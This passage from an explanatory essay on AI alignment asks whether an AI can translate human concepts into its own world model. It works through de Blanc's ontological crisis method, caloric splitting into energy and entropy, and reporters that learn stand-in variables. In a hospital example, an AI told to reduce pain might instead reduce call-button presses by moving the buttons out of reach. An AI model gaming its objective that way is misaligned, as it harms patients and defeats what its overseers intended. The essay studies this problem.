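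Some knowledge is hard to write down even for someone who tries. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". This doesn't always put the knowledge out of an AI's reach, because it may show in what people do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a language model examples of how novice and expert math tutors had responded to the same mistakes by students. The model wrote a list of the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Novices who studied this list came closer to the experts' scores than novices who studied steps that earlier researchers had obtained by interviewing expert tutors. (A language model did the scoring, and the researchers compared its scores with those of experienced tutors.)

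When the AI lacks the data it needs to detect a concept, people can often supply it by adding a sensor, collecting ratings or recording experts at work. They can then check whether the concept can be recovered from the AI's state.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

More data won't help if the AI's model has no place for the concept. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms as distinct objects. The agent then has to work out what its goal means in the new model.

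De Blanc's method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The method looks for two maps. One, φ, turns each new square into probabilities over the old squares. The other, ψ, goes from old to new. (De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it needn't be an exact inverse.) The best maps are those that let each model stand in for the other with as little error as possible. If T₀ and T₁ are the old and new rules for what each action does, and A₀ and A₁ give what the agent sees in each state, the method minimizes

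Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sum runs over the actions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all the states.

To see what one of these terms measures, suppose the agent is on new square 2 and moves right. The new model predicts that it will land on new square 3. To predict the same move through the old model, the best solution de Blanc found maps new square 2 to old square 2, where moving right leads to old square 3. ψ then maps old square 3 to new square 3 with a probability of 0.283 and to new square 4 with a probability of 0.715. Because the correct answer gets a probability of only 0.283, the penalty is log₂(1/0.283), or 1.8 bits. Some penalty is unavoidable, because it takes three moves to cross the old corridor and four to cross the new one.

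This is the resulting map from new squares to old ones:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent evaluates a new square by applying its old goal to whatever the map gives. The right end has a value of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect. The agent can see the ends in both models, so they act as anchors for the rest of the corridor.

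The result is less convincing for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on old square 2, the new middle square would be worth about 0.5. That figure comes from the symmetry of the corridor and doesn't depend on why anyone wanted the agent there. If the reason was a heater on square 2, the middle square might be just as warm or not warm at all.

Other parts of the method are arbitrary too. The formula gives every state the same weight, regardless of how often the agent visits it or how much depends on it. The search began from random values and found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The probabilities for each new state must add up to 1, so every new state has to correspond to something in the old model, even if nothing there matches it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intended it to start a discussion.

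### Three things that can happen to a concept

The theory of caloric shows why "none of these" matters. Around 1800, many scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric that flowed from hot things to cold ones. Suppose someone who believes this gives instructions to an AI that uses modern physics.

| Instruction | Modern counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the boiler at this temperature | Temperature | The concept maps cleanly |
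| Let no caloric be lost in the engine | Energy or entropy | The concept splits in two |
| Fill a jar with pure caloric | None | The concept refers to nothing |

The second instruction is the hardest to deal with. Believers in caloric thought that the amount of caloric stayed the same when hot and cold water mixed. This is true of energy but not of entropy, which increases. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, thought that caloric passed through a steam engine undiminished, as water passes through a mill. In an ideal engine, this is true of entropy but not of heat energy. For example, an ideal engine might take in 1,000 joules of heat at 500 kelvins, do 400 joules of work and release 600 joules of heat at 300 kelvins. The heat falls by 400 joules, but the same amount of entropy enters and leaves the engine, 2 joules per kelvin (1,000/500 and 600/300).

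If "caloric" means entropy, the AI can obey by building an ideal engine. If it means heat energy, the AI can obey only by preventing the engine from doing any work. The speaker never had to choose between the two, so their past statements may not show which one they would want. For the third instruction, a good translator should reply that the thing it refers to doesn't exist, so a method that must always return a counterpart would fail.

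### Values that a good predictor can do without

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that an advanced AI is likely to replace our theoretical concepts but keep our perceptual ones. We no longer share the ancient Greeks' concepts of physics, but our concept of a dog hasn't changed much. This is fairly reassuring, since people care more about dogs than about theoretical entities such as caloric. The essay also describes concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as a pawn in chess, which nobody would need without the game. Ownership and consent seem at least partly like this, and people care about them a great deal.

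An AI can also predict everything it observes without representing what people care about. Say a hospital uses an AI to predict when patients will press the call button. Some patients in severe pain rarely press it, and others press it for minor discomfort. If button presses are the AI's only evidence, it can predict them well with one variable for how often each patient calls. If this AI were told to reduce pain, it might reduce calls instead, perhaps by moving the buttons out of reach.

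Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule this out. It guarantees a translation for variables that two observables each reveal, but nothing the AI observes here, including the calls, reveals who is in pain. A second source of evidence, such as patients' faces, could change that. The concepts most at risk are therefore those whose evidence is private or reaches the AI through only one channel.

### Why a translator returns a stand-in

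Suppose half the patients are in pain. On a given day, 90% of them press the call button, as do 10% of the other patients. Researchers use nurses' labels to train a reporter that predicts from the AI's state which patients are in pain. The reporter learns to use whatever best predicts the labels, which in this case is whether the patient calls. It is right 90% of the time, so it looks like a slightly noisy translator for pain. But on a ward where the buttons are broken, it would report that nobody is in pain.

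*Words that make SENSE*, by Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), may provide a real example. They trained a small network to predict human sensory and motor ratings from the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. On new words, its predictions were better than guessing the average for all 11 features, including touch and smell. They then used the network to choose invented words, such as "crilollering", that should suggest a particular sense or part of the body, and asked 281 students which words did. The students' choices correlated significantly with the predictions for only six features, which did not include touch or smell. The network may have learned which words occur together in texts about smells, which would not help with an invented word. Another possible explanation is that invented words don't suggest smells to people either.

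One sign of a missing counterpart is that the reporter's accuracy stops improving as labels are added. In the hospital, knowing who called leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about pain, and more labels won't reduce it. Mistakes in the labels could produce the same limit, so researchers should have two nurses label each patient independently. If each nurse were wrong 10% of the time, they would agree on only 82% of patients. If the nurses agree on nearly all patients and the reporter still can't exceed 90% accuracy, the problem is probably in the AI's state or in the reporter's ability to read it.

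Another check is to use de Blanc's maps to translate a concept into the other model and back. Suppose a person thinks of the corridor as five squares and the AI thinks of it as four. The person's end squares always come back as themselves. The middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time, and as one of its neighbors the other 72%.

The most direct test uses cases where the concept and its likely stand-in differ, such as patients who are in pain but can't reach a button. To find such cases, someone has to guess what the stand-in might be. A more powerful reporter won't necessarily help. If the AI's state includes raw video of the patients, a powerful enough reporter could learn to recognize pain directly from the video. Its answers might be useful to nurses, but they wouldn't show that the AI takes pain into account when it plans.

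### Do people have to build the meeting point?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect a counterpart at all. *Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear from someone's own position in the world. It argues that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own position, and that these pictures don't automatically line up. On this view, the important task is to build a meeting point that keeps the AI's reasoning answerable to what people care about.

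The paper proposes an unequal division of work, in which people decide which lasting things there are, such as patients, beds and diamonds, and the AI then infers the events that happen to them, such as a fall or a theft. People have this role because they are accountable for the results and live in the situation, not because machines are unable to identify objects.

A defender of anchor variables could reply that people and machines can agree on what counts as a patient only if both can already pick out roughly the same people, and that a variable both can recover makes this possible. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. People who trust a fake video might agree with a machine that "the diamond" means whatever the camera shows.

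The phenomenological view gives a better account of how to choose what to compare. The theory of natural latents has no complete rule for dividing the world into observables, and people's purposes may have to decide how to divide it. Purposes also seem the right guide when a concept splits. Caloric, for example, split into energy and entropy, and no measurement could show which of the two a believer in caloric should have wanted to keep.

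Sometimes people can build an anchor. The hospital could ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 every morning and give the AI the results. People would choose the scale, but both they and the AI could recover the number. A patient who never presses the button might still rate their pain as a 2.
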